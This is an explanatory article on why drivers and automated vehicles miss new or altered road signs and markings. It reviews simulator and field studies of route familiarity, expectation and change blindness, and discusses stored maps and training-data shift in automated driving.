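# How drivers and automated vehicles miss new or unfamiliar road signs and markings

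## What makes a sign or marking new, and the steps at which it can be missed

Road agencies direct traffic with signs, signals, markings, cones and barriers, which are together called traffic control devices. An agency may change which road has priority at a junction, repaint the lanes, close a lane for a month, or install a kind of signal that nobody in the county has seen before. Drivers miss some of these changes, and so do the systems that now do part or all of the driving. Psychologists attribute drivers' misses mostly to attention and to what drivers expect to see, while engineers attribute the systems' misses to training data and stored maps, though the two explanations partly overlap.

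In the United States, the national standard for road signs and markings is the Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices (MUTCD), which the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) publishes. The current text is the eleventh edition, FHWA's *MUTCD* (2023), with a first revision that FHWA put into force on 5 March 2026 through a notice in the Federal Register (2026). That revision makes only technical corrections, but a 2021 law requires an update every four years. States get two years to update their own manuals to match, and agencies replace most outdated devices gradually, so old and new designs are in use together for years. FHWA also lets an agency replace a worn-out sign with another of the same old design where one modern sign in a row of old ones would confuse people.

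### Five kinds of novelty

A device can be new to a road user in quite different ways.

1. The road user has never seen this type of device. FHWA holds two colours, coral and light blue, in reserve for meanings it has not yet assigned. The first coral sign on an American road will be new in this sense to every driver and every recognition program.
2. A known device stands in a new place. A traffic signal goes up at a crossroads that never had one.
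3. An agency has changed or removed a known device. An all-way stop loses the stop signs on one of its roads, and cross traffic no longer stops.
4. A known device means something else in another country. A yellow line along an American road separates opposing traffic. In Germany yellow lines mark a temporary layout at roadworks and override the white ones.
5. A temporary layout overrides the permanent one. In a work zone, where construction changes the layout or the rules for a time, cones lead traffic across a line that drivers may not normally cross.

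Whether a sign or marking is new depends partly on who sees it. The missing stop sign can mislead drivers who remember it, while a visitor sees only a junction without one and may drive through it more carefully than local drivers do. The yellow line is a problem for visitors instead. Automated vehicles differ from both groups. A program trained on thousands of yield signs has no difficulty recognising another on a new corner, but the vehicle's stored map may not show a sign there.

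Agencies try to help drivers who remember the old arrangement. The standard American signs include warnings for a new traffic pattern and for new signal operation, and a small plaque reading NEW, which helps only drivers who look at it. The Delaware Administrative Code's *NEW and NEW TRAFFIC PATTERN Plaques* allows an agency to mount that plaque above the sign for a new regulation but requires the agency to remove it within six months, in effect a rough official guess at how long a rule stays new.

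### Four steps between the sign and the brake

To obey a sign or marking, a road user has to detect it, recognise what it is, interpret what it requires at that location, and respond in time. Traffic engineers use nearly the same steps. FHWA divides perception-response time into detection, recognition, decision and reaction, and the National Academies' *Diagnostic Assessment and Countermeasure Selection* (2024), a handbook for people who investigate crash sites, lists detection, identification, decision and response. Interpretation needs its own step because a driver can recognise a yield sign and still think it applies to the other lane.

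Most measured perception-response times fall between 0.5 and 2.5 seconds, according to the National Academies, and highway designers use 2.5 seconds to cover most drivers. At 45 mph a car covers 66 feet a second, so it travels 165 feet before the brakes take effect. For unusual or complex situations, the World Road Association calls for four to six seconds, or up to 396 feet at the same speed. The National Academies treat that figure as a rule of thumb. They also warn that real events do not always contain all four stages, and that a driver's first identification may be wrong.

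### A driver meets a new yield sign

Suppose a woman has driven the same 45 mph road to work for three years and has always had priority at one junction. Overnight, the county puts a yield sign on her approach. The sign meets FHWA's rules. It is a triangle 36 inches on a side, reflects headlights back to the driver, and stands where drivers must yield. There may also be a warning sign ahead of it. FHWA suggests about 360 feet of notice where drivers may have to stop from 45 mph.

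A driver's own experience can keep her from detecting a new sign or marking. Familiarity is what she has learned from earlier trips on the same road. Expectation is what she assumes will come next, based on either that familiarity or the road's design. The National Academies distinguish long-term expectations, such as red for stop or the layout of one's own street, from short-term ones that form during the trip. For example, after several sharp curves with warning signs, drivers expect a sign before the next sharp curve. Familiarity and expectation are mostly useful. A driver who knows about the stop sign beyond a bend starts slowing before she can see it, and the same handbook lists an unfamiliar neighbourhood among the things that lengthen response time. They cause problems when the road changes and the driver still expects what was there before.

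Expectation differs from familiarity, because a driver can have firm expectations about a road she has never used if it looks like a kind of road she knows. *The failure to respond to changes in the road environment* describes an experiment with a road turned into a No-Entry road, and attributes the misses to expectations from the road's design rather than simply to familiarity.

Martens (2004), in *Stimuli fixation and manual response as a function of expectancies*, argued that on a predictable road, expectations replace much of a driver's active looking. The driver may then fail to look at something new, or may look at it without perceiving it. In the laboratory test, participants did not steer. They watched purple circles approach along a virtual road, one every 1.1 seconds, and pressed a button whenever the nearest circle turned into an oval. For twelve participants, circles and ovals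 strictly alternated, and this group missed about 4% of the ovals in the first session. In the second session, after about eight minutes, one oval appeared where a circle was due, and eight of the twelve did not press the button. Two more out-of-turn ovals appeared in the third session, and seven people missed each of them.

That is a large increase from 4%, though it is based on twelve people and very few irregular ovals. The eye-tracking data fit the theory, since in the first two sessions this group spent less time looking at the expected circles than at the expected ovals. But when a participant did not press the button, the result does not show which step failed. Martens acknowledged that some participants may have noticed the oval and not responded, and the same uncertainty applies to any study that records only whether a driver braked.

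Drivers may miss a new sign because of inattentional blindness or change blindness. Inattentional blindness is failing to notice something in plain view because attention is elsewhere. In a famous demonstration, people busy with a visual task overlooked a person in a gorilla suit. Change blindness is failing to notice that something differs from how it was before. In *The hazards of perception*, Gunnell, Kunar and colleagues (2019) demonstrated it to drivers on an English police course with pairs of street scenes that differed in one detail. Each picture appeared for three quarters of a second, with a quarter-second of blank grey in between to mask the flicker that would normally reveal the change. They also describe an older experiment in which only half the pedestrians noticed when another experimenter took the place of the one they were talking to, while workmen carried a door between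 them.

If the commuter is thinking about a meeting and doesn't notice the yield sign, she has experienced inattentional blindness, and she drives into the junction without giving way. If she reads the sign and gives way without realising that it wasn't there last week, she has experienced change blindness, but comes to no harm. It is also uncertain how far the laboratory effect carries over to road signs. Gunnell and colleagues say change blindness may play a role in road safety, but the blank in their experiment lasted a quarter of a second, while a night passed between the commuter's drives.

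The driver should recognize the sign easily, because she has known yield signs since she learned to drive. Interpreting it is harder. For three years the other traffic gave way, so she may think the sign is meant for the side road. If she needs an extra second to work this out, she will be 66 feet closer to the junction when she brakes.

### A vehicle meets the same sign

How a car's software responds to the sign depends first on what the software is designed to do. Driver assistance steers, brakes or warns while a human remains responsible for driving. An automated driving system does the whole driving task within stated conditions, with no human driver needed. A car whose assistance only holds lane and speed may have no function for yield signs. If so, it will continue towards the junction, and the driver must give way. In a driverless car, nobody on board can catch a missed sign. Human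 staff may advise the vehicle from a distance (remote assistance) when it requests help or gets stuck, but an undetected sign does not itself trigger a request. FHWA now counts driving automation systems among the operators that agencies can address with traffic control devices.

*Road Infrastructure Perception for Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026), sorts what an automated vehicle must perceive by its function in driving. Geometric elements, such as lane lines, curbs and the way lanes connect at a junction, give the road its shape. Functional elements, such as drivable surface and parking slots, determine where the vehicle can go. Signs, traffic lights, stop lines and painted arrows are regulatory elements because they convey the rules. The survey acknowledges that these categories overlap. They can also conflict, as in a lane closure where cones take away drivable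 space but the painted lane lines continue straight ahead. This conflict matters for closed freeway lanes of the kind involved in Waymo's robotaxi recalls of 2026.

Automated vehicles read signs mostly with cameras, because signs are small and their meaning is in their colour and symbols. Lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, provides shape and position. It detects curbs and road edges well but is of little use for reading what is printed on a sign. Satellite positioning, motion sensors and the stored map are used mainly to keep the camera and lidar data aligned.

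At 300 feet the yield sign fills a small patch of the camera image, and a branch or low sun can hide it. The software processes each frame the same way on the first trip and the five-hundredth, so repeating the route does not make it less likely to detect the sign. It then labels the sign. Many programs are closed-set classifiers, which must assign every input to one of a fixed list of classes, but "yield" is on the list, so they should label this sign correctly.

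Existing tests cover the interpretation step least. Zhao and colleagues find that most collections of sign images label each sign as an isolated object and rarely record which lane, direction or manoeuvre it governs. A program can therefore score very well on such a collection without being tested on whether it connects this sign with the lane it governs. Attaching a correct label to the wrong lane leads to the wrong manoeuvre, however good the image. To respond to the sign, the planning software has to slow the car and find a gap in the crossing traffic.

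### The stored map as a kind of expectation

Many automated vehicles also carry a prior map, a detailed stored map of lanes, signs and signals. The vehicle finds its position on the map by matching camera and lidar data against stored features. It then retrieves the lanes and rules for the road ahead and checks them against what it senses. *RTMap* (2025) lists precise positioning within the map and detection of changes, such as altered lanes or construction zones, as essential for using information from earlier drives.

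Checking the maps against the road is the weak point. *Online Mapping for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes people annotating roads by hand with centimetre accuracy, and calls reliable detection of every local change an open problem. These maps also have layers that go out of date together but must be updated separately. According to *SceneEdited* (2025), researchers have put much work into updating the semantic layer and very little into the three-dimensional point cloud. Its benchmark provides outdated and current versions of the point cloud, so developers can test methods for updating it as well as for detecting changes.

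A prior map works somewhat like a driver's expectation because it supplies what should come next before the sensors detect it. If a truck hides a stop line, the vehicle can still slow in time because the line is on the map, much as a driver slows for a stop sign she knows is beyond the bend. On the morning the new yield sign appears, however, the map still gives the vehicle priority. If the camera detects the sign, the software may follow the camera, follow the map, or slow down because they conflict, depending on how the developers designed it.

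Unlike expectation, which reduced the time Martens's participants spent looking, an outdated map entry does not by itself make the camera record less. The resemblance is closer in some systems, which use the map to choose which part of the image to search for a traffic light. A fleet can also share one map, so a single outdated entry gives every passing vehicle the wrong information and a single correction fixes it for all of them, whereas each commuter has to notice the yield sign herself.

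### When the training data and the road differ

A map can be perfectly current and the software still fail, because what it learned in training no longer fits. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained or tested on and what it meets in use. Let x stand for the input, say an image of a sign, and y for the correct reading of it. The training examples come from a joint distribution p_train(x, y), which gives the probability of each pairing of image and reading. On the road the pairings come from p_use(x, y), and there is a shift whenever

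p_train(x, y) ≠ p_use(x, y).

The inequality covers different problems. When a sign's appearance changes, p(x) differs but p(y | x), the correct reading of a given image, does not. A yield sign with faded red paint is still a yield sign, and training on more pictures of faded signs will help. A new class is a reading with p_train(y) = 0 and p_use(y) > 0, as the first coral sign would be. A closed-set classifier must get it wrong, even in a sharp picture. The remedy is either to add a label and retrain or to use open-set recognition, which can also answer that an input belongs to none of the known classes.

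When a marking's meaning changes, so does p(y | x), the probability of meaning y given image x. The German yellow line may look identical to the American one, so training on another million American pictures would only reinforce the error. Without the country as an input, the program can't learn which meaning applies, however much data it has.

By this measure, a familiar yield sign on a new corner is hardly a shift for sign-recognition software, which has already learned both the image and its label. Any error is more likely to come from the map or from deciding which lane the sign governs, and retraining that software would not fix either problem.

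Developers can easily overlook a shift because of how they usually test. They shuffle one collection of images, train on most of it and test on the rest. The test images therefore come from the same cities, cameras and seasons as the training images, and the score only measures performance on p_train. Zhao and colleagues conclude that such random splits often overstate robustness on real roads. They call for tests across regions, weather, time and regulations, including worn markings and temporary construction zones. One measure in their survey is the relative drop from the home score to the score elsewhere. For example, a program that read 95% of signs correctly at home and 76% abroad would lose a fifth of its score, but a random split of the home images would not reveal this drop.

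## Drivers on a road they know: experiments with changed signs

Marieke Martens and Micah Fox put drivers in nearly the same position as the commuter. A yield sign appeared one day, without warning, on a road where the drivers had always had priority. Martens's *The Danger of Incorrect Expectations in Driving* describes that experiment and another on the more basic question of whether people look at a road less as they get to know it.

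In the more basic study, Martens and Fox randomly assigned 28 experienced drivers either to drive an 18 km route or to watch it on video, four times a day on three days. The route was a two-lane rural road with an 80 km/h limit and one small built-up area. The time participants spent glancing at objects along the road fell over the three days, by far more than chance would explain (F(2,52) = 47.23, p < 0.0001). The pattern differed slightly between driving and watching (F(2,52) = 3.84, p < 0.028), so video is a slightly imperfect substitute for driving.

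Shorter glances at signs can give drivers more time to watch other traffic. They are a problem only if they are too short for drivers to see that a sign has changed.

### A priority road becomes a yield road

In the yield-sign experiment, twelve people drove a rural route with one urban area in a low-cost simulator that recorded their eye movements. They drove it 24 times, five times a day, and had priority at one intersection every time. On the last drive, a different sign at that intersection and new road markings both required the driver to give way.

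Martens and Fox (2007) report in *Do familiarity and expectations change perception?* that only two of the twelve drivers showed any response, and both responded too late, after they had crossed the new markings.

The drivers had glanced at the sign, so their failure to respond cannot be explained by their looking elsewhere. Martens and Fox conclude that the drivers did not process the sign enough to act on it, but an eye tracker cannot show whether they failed to recognise it or failed to realise that it applied to them.

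With practice, the drivers glanced at signs along the route more briefly but remembered them better. Oddly, they still drove past the one that had changed. A plausible explanation is that they were relying on memory for what they used to get from longer glances, and their memory was out of date at one intersection.

Martens explains such misses with three levels of performance, taken from the engineer Jens Rasmussen. Driving in a strange city centre is knowledge-based. Everything is new, the driver works hard, and a visitor can miss a yield sign because she has too much to take in. Giving priority is rule-based. The driver applies a practised "if this, then that" rule, and her expectations control what she selects so strongly that she does not notice a sign that doesn't fit them. A commuter can therefore miss the same yield sign because she does not expect it. Lane keeping is skill-based.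 What the driver sees directly guides her hands, and her expectations have little effect.

Two of the twelve drivers responded, which is statistically compatible with a true response rate anywhere between about 2% and 48%. The result therefore supports the claim that most drivers on this road would miss the change, but little more precise than that. It also comes from a single changed intersection. All twelve drivers had practised the route, so the experiment didn't measure how many newcomers would have yielded. Familiarity may not explain every failure, since some drivers in Martens's later No-Entry experiment went wrong even on their first drive.

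### Twenty sessions on one road

Samuel Charlton and Nicola Starkey, psychologists at the University of Waikato in New Zealand, tested a much wider range of changes over a much longer time and found that drivers got better at noticing some of them as the road became familiar. This suggests that familiarity doesn't simply make people pay less attention, which would make them worse at noticing every kind of change.

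*Does Familiarity breed inattention?* (Charlton and Starkey, 2012) describes an experiment in which 29 people came to a simulator regularly for about three months. They sat in a complete BMW in front of three large screens and drove a 24 km rural road modelled on a real state highway, with a short break halfway. Five dropped out, and 24 finished all 20 sessions. A control group of 30 drove in only one session.

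At the start of every session, the researchers told drivers to sound the horn whenever they noticed a Volkswagen Beetle or anything interesting, unusual or hazardous, and to name it aloud. In sessions 3, 12 and 19, the researchers altered the road without telling the drivers. They removed a farm silo, added sheds, put up new warning signs, took away lane lines for 160 metres, and changed a direction sign from English to German.

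Hardly anyone noticed the changes beside the road. Nobody reported the missing silo, fewer than one in ten reported a new shed, and only two drivers in all three sessions mentioned the German. For some of the other changes, the table shows how many practised drivers reported each one, calculated from the published percentages.

| Change | Session 3 (29 drivers) | Session 12 (26 drivers) | Session 19 (24 drivers) |
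|---|---|---|---|
| New warning sign (a different one each time) | 12 (41%) | 9 (35%) | 5 (21%) |
| Centre line removed | 24 (83%) | 23 (88%) | 22 (92%) |
| Edge lines removed | 14 (48%) | 18 (69%) | 20 (83%) |
| Three white dots added across the lane | 6 (21%) | 6 (23%) | 7 (29%) |
| Police car added | 18 (62%) | 18 (69%) | 15 (63%) |

The first row is the one relevant to the commuter. The signs were a horse and rider, then children, then a pedestrian, so some of the decline could be due to the signs themselves. The control group is a fairer comparison because those drivers passed the same pedestrian sign as the practised drivers in session 19. Nineteen of the 30 control drivers reported it, compared with five of the 24 who knew the road, which is a big difference even for groups this small.

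Charlton and Starkey measured only what drivers reported. By session 19 the practised drivers had heard the same request nineteen times, and they may have grown tired of sounding the horn for signs they had seen. The total number of things they reported fell over the months, but reports of missing edge lines rose, which weariness cannot explain.

That rise is the most interesting result, but it is less solid than it looks. For the centre line, the number of drivers who noticed the change fell from 24 to 22, and the percentage rose only because five drivers had left the study. The rise is clearer for the edge lines. Even if all five had missed the change in session 3, the rate among the remaining drivers would still have climbed from 58% to 83%. But the researchers removed the same kinds of line each time, whereas each warning sign was new, so drivers may partly have learned that lines on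 this road sometimes vanish.

Practice also seems to have made the drivers faster. Those who noticed the missing centre line sounded the horn an average of about 7 metres before the gap in session 3 and about 20 metres before it in session 19, a difference of roughly half a second at the road's limit of 100 km/h. The drivers also spotted the Volkswagens from farther away as the experiment went on, at about 44 metres by the fifth session and between 140 and 200 metres by the halfway point.

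Meanwhile, the drivers felt that they were paying less attention. By the fifth or sixth session, some volunteered that they were "zoning out" or driving on autopilot. The drivers' difficulty ratings fell until about session 7. When the researchers kept every bend of the road but replaced the trees and removed the landmarks, the ratings jumped back to the level of the first session or above. The drivers had apparently become familiar with the look of the road more than its shape.

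### The tandem model

Charlton and Starkey explain the pattern with their tandem model, in which two processes share the work of driving. The operating process is conscious and deliberate. The monitoring process runs continuously, without the driver's awareness, and compares what the driver sees with templates stored from earlier driving, especially templates of errors and hazards. As long as the scene matches the templates, the monitoring process can handle most of the driving alone. Each trip makes the templates broader and more refined, so fewer situations need conscious attention.

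Drivers constantly use the centre line to keep their position, so the monitoring process checks for it. When the line disappears, the mismatch is immediate, and drivers notice it even if their minds are elsewhere. The process does not depend on a silo, which plays no part in steering. The Volkswagens are a different case because the drivers had practised looking for them in every session until the search became automatic. Several said they had begun reaching for the headlight stalk when they saw a Beetle while driving their own cars.

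Inattention alone therefore does not explain the results. Drivers did pay less conscious attention to the road, but a second way of detecting things took over, which was quicker for some cues and nearly useless for others. *Driving on familiar roads* (Charlton and Starkey, 2013), the journal version of the research, suggests that this helps explain why people most often crash close to home. It may, but people also do much of their driving close to home, and crash counts alone do not show a higher risk per kilometre.

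The tandem model is better at explaining results than at predicting them, because whether monitoring was tuned to a change is inferred from whether drivers noticed it. The researchers also replaced the dashed centre line with a solid one for 160 metres, and only one driver reported the change, in session 19. A solid line works as well as a dashed one for steering, but in many countries it also forbids drivers to cross. Drivers could therefore easily notice that a line had gone but fail to notice that its rule had changed.

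Charlton and Starkey recommend that road designers put important cues where practised drivers are likely to look, such as in the road markings. The yield-sign experiment suggests a limit to that advice. Martens and Fox changed the markings as well as the sign, and ten of their twelve drivers crossed the new markings without reacting. In the New Zealand simulator, too, fewer than a third of drivers ever reported the white dots across their lane. Drivers who know a road are good at detecting the loss of a line they steer by, but neither experiment gives much reason to think they detect a new mark painted across their path.

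### Missing a higher speed limit

The changes described so far were ones that a road agency makes once. On many motorways, however, the speed limit varies and is shown on electronic signs above the lanes, so drivers have good reason to think it could have changed since their last trip.

Harms and Brookhuis (2016), in *Dynamic traffic management on a familiar road*, had 24 people drive the same route 19 times on five days in a simulator. Part of the route was a motorway where overhead signs regularly showed a speed limit of 80 km/h. On the 19th drive, four of eight consecutive signs showed 100 km/h instead. After passing all of them, 14 of the 24 drivers (58.3%) had not noticed that the limit had gone up.

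Harms and Brookhuis compare this with 6.25%, the share that they would expect to miss the change by chance. That figure is what one gets by treating each of the four changed signs as a coin toss. If a driver has an even chance of noticing each sign, and the signs are independent of each other, the chance of missing all four is

(1/2)⁴ = 1/16 = 6.25%,

or one or two people out of 24.

The 6.25% benchmark assumes that a driver has a one-half chance of noticing each sign, but there is no particular reason to choose that figure. If the chance is q for each sign and the signs are independent, the share of drivers who miss all four is (1 − q)⁴, and a share of 58.3% implies that q is only about 0.13, or roughly one in eight. Independence is doubtful, because a driver who has stopped reading the signs above the road will miss the fourth as surely as the first. The result would look the same if 14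 drivers had stopped reading them and the other ten read every one. The 6.25% is therefore a weak benchmark, and the main finding is that 14 of the 24 drivers missed all four signs.

Lack of motivation does not explain the misses. In a Dutch account of the experiment in *Verkeersmanagement*, Harms (2013) reports that all the drivers had said beforehand that speed limits were very important to them, and that even people who complained about the low limit failed to see that it had risen. An earlier conference summary, *DVM en de waarneembaarheid van verandering* (Harms, 2012), concludes that drivers who do not follow such signs are often unable to perceive the change, and that agencies are too quick to assume they are unwilling.

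Of the nine drivers who said they had expected that the limit might change, five saw the change, compared with four of the other fifteen. Harms's conclusion that expectation had no influence is too strong, because the first rate is about twice the second, and an experiment with 24 drivers could not reliably detect a difference of that size.

Missing an increase in the speed limit is also harmless. The driver continues at 80 where she may do 100, and nothing happens to correct her. Harms and Brookhuis point out that if the limit dropped from 100 to 80 instead, the same inattention would immediately make her speed unintentionally. But fewer drivers might miss a decrease, because on a real motorway a lower limit often comes with slowing traffic ahead, which gives drivers a second cue.

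Harms describes some supporting evidence from a real road, an exploratory measurement on a 6.3 km stretch with variable speed limits. Drivers who were on the stretch when the limit went up were going no faster on average at its end than those who had driven it before the increase. Average speed rose only among drivers who had encountered only the higher limit. Drivers who were there during the change may have missed the signs, but they may also have seen the new limit and been content with their speed.

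### Obeying a sign and forgetting it

Harms and Brookhuis found that different ways of measuring whether a driver had noticed gave different results. (The Dutch accounts put the number of drivers who were aware at nine, and the 2016 article puts it at ten.) A later experiment suggests that noticing is even harder to measure, because drivers can obey a sign they do not remember.

Harms, Dijksterhuis and colleagues (2019), in *Don’t shoot the messenger*, had 32 people repeatedly drive a simulated 9 km motorway with a large electronic message sign over it. The sign stayed blank for half of them during the first eight drives. The other half saw a blank sign once, then advertisements or a road-safety slogan. On the ninth drive, the sign showed a message that the road ahead was closed and that drivers should leave at the next exit.

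Most drivers took the exit, including 13 of the 16 who had seen advertisements and 12 of the 16 for whom the sign had been blank. But when the researchers asked during the next drive what the sign had displayed, four of the 13 named an advertisement instead of the instruction they had followed minutes earlier. All four recognised the instruction when it was described to them in the final questionnaire.

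Some drivers also noticed the sign but did not act on it. Of the seven who stayed on the motorway, four could recall the message, and some had wondered aloud whether they had read it correctly. The other three seem to have missed it altogether, and they were the only drivers who did not slow slightly as they passed the sign.

This weakens any result that depends on asking people what they saw, including part of the speed-limit experiment and, to some extent, the horn reports in New Zealand. Harms and colleagues recall that one driver in the 2016 study obeyed a sudden reduction in the limit but had no memory of it, which Harms and Brookhuis had set aside as an anomaly. *In traffic we see more than we think* (2021), a University of Groningen news release about Harms's doctoral research, adds that pedestrians avoided a signboard on a familiar pavement but could not remember it immediately afterwards.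 The yield-sign result is not affected, because Martens and Fox looked at what the drivers did.

Differences between the signs surely explain part of why familiar drivers mostly obeyed the detour message but had driven straight through the yield sign. The detour message was a large overhead text, and drivers had at least nine seconds between passing it and reaching the exit. They had also had only an hour and a half in total to get used to the road. Harms and colleagues propose a further reason. The 16 drivers who had seen advertisements had practised reading a sign whose text kept changing, and all of them had come to expect changes. They slowed less than the control group as they approached the detour message and complied at least as often. The twelve drivers in the yield-sign experiment had learned from 24 identical drives to expect no change.

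If so, practice can work in an agency's favour, but making a sign more eye-catching can backfire. Harms and Brookhuis (2017), in *Traffic management*, had 255 people watch a video of a motorway 13 times before the speed limit changed, and told them to press the space bar when they detected a change. Leaving the signs blank beforehand made no difference. Flashing amber lights and a moving wave of light made people worse at detecting the new limit, apparently because the motion drew their attention away from the number. This was by far the largest of these experiments, but its participants were watching for changes and were not driving.

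### Familiar routes outside the simulator

A larger sample does not remove the main doubt about simulators, which is that drivers cannot get hurt in them and so may let their minds wander in a way they would not on a real road.

Young, Mackenzie and colleagues (2017), in *Familiarity breeds contempt for the road ahead*, tested this with a 45-year-old driving instructor who had eight years in the job and might be expected to resist it. She drove the same 11.6-mile loop around Nottingham 28 times in her own car, wearing eye-tracking glasses, with an experimenter in the back seat. The researchers left out the first two drives, when she was still receiving directions, and one with poor data. They then sorted every fixation on five stretches of road by what she was looking at.

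Over successive drives, she spent a growing share of her time on all five stretches looking at things off the road that were irrelevant to safety (correlations with drive number of 0.54 to 0.69). On four of the five, she spent less and less time looking at the road far ahead (correlations of −0.45 to −0.59). Her use of the mirrors did not change.

Her glances at signs showed no trend, which seems to contradict Martens and Fox. Young and colleagues suggest that most of the decline had already happened in the two drives they left out. It is equally possible that she looked at signs too little for a decline to show, since they took up less than 2% of her looking time on every stretch.

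The study followed only one driver, so its results may not apply to drivers in general. The trend in her gaze over 25 usable drives is fairly convincing, but its cause is uncertain because she was also getting used to the glasses and to being watched. No hazard arose on any drive, so the study cannot show that she would have responded late to one. Young and colleagues acknowledge these limits. The study does show that a professional driver's gaze can change on real roads, under observation, in the way the simulator results suggest.

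The drift may be reversible. Yanko and Spalek, in *Route familiarity breeds inattention* (2013), had simulator drivers follow a car that braked at random places. Those who knew the route followed more closely and were slower to notice pedestrians approaching the road. According to Young and colleagues, the control group had driven just as often on different routes, so practice with the simulator does not explain the difference. The effects disappeared when the experimenters made the drivers concentrate on driving, which suggests that their thoughts had been wandering, and a warning can interrupt that. The slowness to notice pedestrians does not fit easily with the New Zealand results, because an approaching pedestrian is the sort of cue that a well-tuned monitoring process ought to catch.

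*The Real-World Effects of Route Familiarity on Drivers' Eye Fixations* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) offers a partial counterexample from Changsha, China. Twelve drivers drove a 9 km urban route on twelve consecutive days, and the researchers compared their last drive with the first drive of twelve people who hardly knew the route. At intersections, the familiar drivers spent less time looking straight ahead (about 82% against 86%). They looked more often at the side windows and mirrors, where crossing and overtaking traffic appears, and the researchers found no sign that they were more distracted.

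Drivers who know a road look ahead less in both Nottingham and Changsha, but they use the spare time differently, because a busy junction gives them more to usefully check than an empty country lane. Similarly, the review *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021) describes a simulation in which the type of road affected attention to hazards more than familiarity did. How drivers feel about the risk may matter too. In *How Drivers’ Risk Perception Changes While Driving on Familiar and Unfamiliar Roads*, Budak, Öztürk and colleagues (2021) asked 479 Turkish drivers to rate the risk of 34 situations from 1 to 5. The average was 3.54 for a road they used regularly and 3.92 for a new one.

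Other recent studies have mostly looked at related questions. *Change blindness in simulated driving in individuals with homonymous visual field loss* describes a simulator experiment in which objects at an intersection changed while the driver was looking the other way. Drivers with normal sight missed changes too, and some missed far more than others, so an average over twelve people should be treated with caution. Angioi and Bassani (2022), in *The implications of situation and route familiarity for driver-pedestrian interaction*, separated knowing a route from knowing a kind of situation, and found that the two lead to different behaviour at pedestrian crossings. None of these later studies changed the priority at a familiar junction with a larger group of drivers. Harms, Burdett and Charlton (2021) note in a systematic review, *The role of route familiarity in traffic participants’ behaviour*,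 that research on familiar routes remains uncommon, although people do much of their travelling on them.

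## Signs where drivers do not expect them: the No-Entry and stop-sign experiments

If drivers missed changed signs only because they were familiar with the road, newcomers would not miss them. Martens tested this in a high-end simulator, where an ordinary road became a No-Entry road after 19 drives. Some participants had driven the same route every time, while for others parts of the road environment had varied between drives.

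Both groups responded equally poorly, and several people drove into the road despite the sign. If the misses came from memories of one particular road, the drivers with 19 identical drives should have done worse. This comparison is fairly weak evidence by itself, because a simulator experiment can easily fail to detect a modest difference between groups. The first drive provides stronger evidence, because some drivers entered an unexpected No-Entry road then too, although they had no earlier trip to remember.

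Martens therefore looked for the source of the expectation in the design of the road. An experienced driver has turned into thousands of ordinary roads, and nearly all of them were open to her. She has good reason to assume another road that looks the same is open too, and checking every time would take attention she could use elsewhere.

When an agency closes a road to entering traffic by changing only the sign, most of what drivers see still suggests that they can enter. The drivers who missed a new yield sign at a junction had practised the route, but they may also have been responding to a road that still looked like a priority road.

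### Stop signs in the middle of a block

Drivers also learn where signs usually stand. In *What controls attention in natural environments?*, Shinoda, Hayhoe and Shrivastava (2001) tested whether a stop sign attracts a driver's attention by itself or whether the driver has to be looking for one. People drove through a virtual environment in which a no-parking sign briefly became a stop sign.

Whether drivers noticed the sign depended heavily on the researchers' instructions and on the sign's immediate surroundings. If the sign attracted attention by itself, neither should have mattered much. Shinoda and colleagues concluded that drivers must actively search for signs, and that they search more often where experience has taught them to expect one.

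Hayhoe and Ballard (2005), in *Eye movements in natural behavior*, report that about 45% of drivers' fixations fell close to intersections, and that drivers were more likely to notice stop signs there than in the middle of a block. The 45% is hard to interpret without knowing how much time drivers spent near intersections, because it would show no preference if they spent 45% of their time there. The difference in detection is better evidence that they had learned where to look.

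Some simple arithmetic shows why the sign had to be brief. Suppose a driver checks the place where the sign stands at random moments, r times a second on average, and the sign is visible for T seconds. The chance that she checks at least once while it is there is

1 − e^(−rT).

The checking rates in this example are invented. If a driver checks for signs on average once a second near intersections and once every five seconds mid-block, she has a 63% chance of looking at a sign that is visible for one second near an intersection and an 18% chance mid-block. A permanent sign that she can read from 300 feet is visible for about 4.5 seconds at 45 mph, which raises her chances to 99% and 60%.

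Drivers miss a sign that appears only briefly more often than they would miss a permanent one, so the experiment cannot show how many would miss a real mid-block stop sign. It does show that drivers look for signs more in some places than in others. On a real road, this matters most where a bend or a parked truck hides the sign until drivers are close to it.

People can learn such probabilities without instruction. *A Literature Review of Inattentional and Change Blindness in Transportation* (Hannon, 2009) describes an experiment by Droll and colleagues in which some objects changed more often than others. Participants learned the pattern from experience and looked more at the objects that changed more often.

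### Looking at a sign without taking it in

One look is often not enough, as the yield-sign experiment showed, but the arithmetic above assumes that it is. An experiment with virtual bricks suggests why one look can fail.

Triesch and colleagues, whose work Hayhoe and Ballard describe, had people pick up bricks of two heights and place them on conveyor belts. On some trials a brick changed height while the person was carrying it. People rarely noticed when height did not matter to the task. They noticed more often when height determined both which bricks to pick up first and which belt to use than when it determined only which to pick up first. Some people missed the change even while looking directly at the brick.

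When people look at something, they seem to take in mainly what they need for the task at that moment. A driver who glances at a sign to confirm that she has reached her turning may take in only that, and nothing about priority. But this evidence comes from a task with bricks, which is very different from driving, and the analogy would be stronger if somebody had varied what drivers needed from the same sign.

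Martens (2011), in *Change detection in traffic*, used real street scenes to study the link between looking and noticing. She showed 131 people six films of a drive around the same block, shot from the driver's viewpoint, and asked them to look for a traffic-related change from one drive to the next. In the sixth film, one traffic sign was replaced by a different one. She tested four types of change and used an eye tracker to measure how long people looked at the signs.

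People who looked longer at traffic signs in general were more likely to notice the change. Those who noticed it then looked longer still at the changed sign, so a long look at that sign may be a result of noticing the change. How long people looked at the other signs is not affected by this problem, but careful viewers may both look longer and be better at comparing what they see with what they remember. Neither result proves that making a driver look a fraction of a second longer would make her notice the change.

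People also noticed changes more often when the old and new signs differed more, when the new sign did not fit the scene, and when an audio message raised their attention. Changes between similar signs are harder to notice, which is a practical problem for road agencies because standard signs are designed to look alike. For example, when a speed limit changes from 50 to 30, the sign's shape, colour and position stay the same.

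It is less clear how a sign's fit with its surroundings affects whether drivers notice it. Drivers noticed a stop sign less in the middle of a block, where it doesn't fit, than at an intersection, and they went past a No-Entry sign on an ordinary road, where it doesn't fit either. But Hannon cites Stirk and Underwood, who found that people overlooked changes most when the changed object belonged in the scene. They found no effect of how visually striking the change was.

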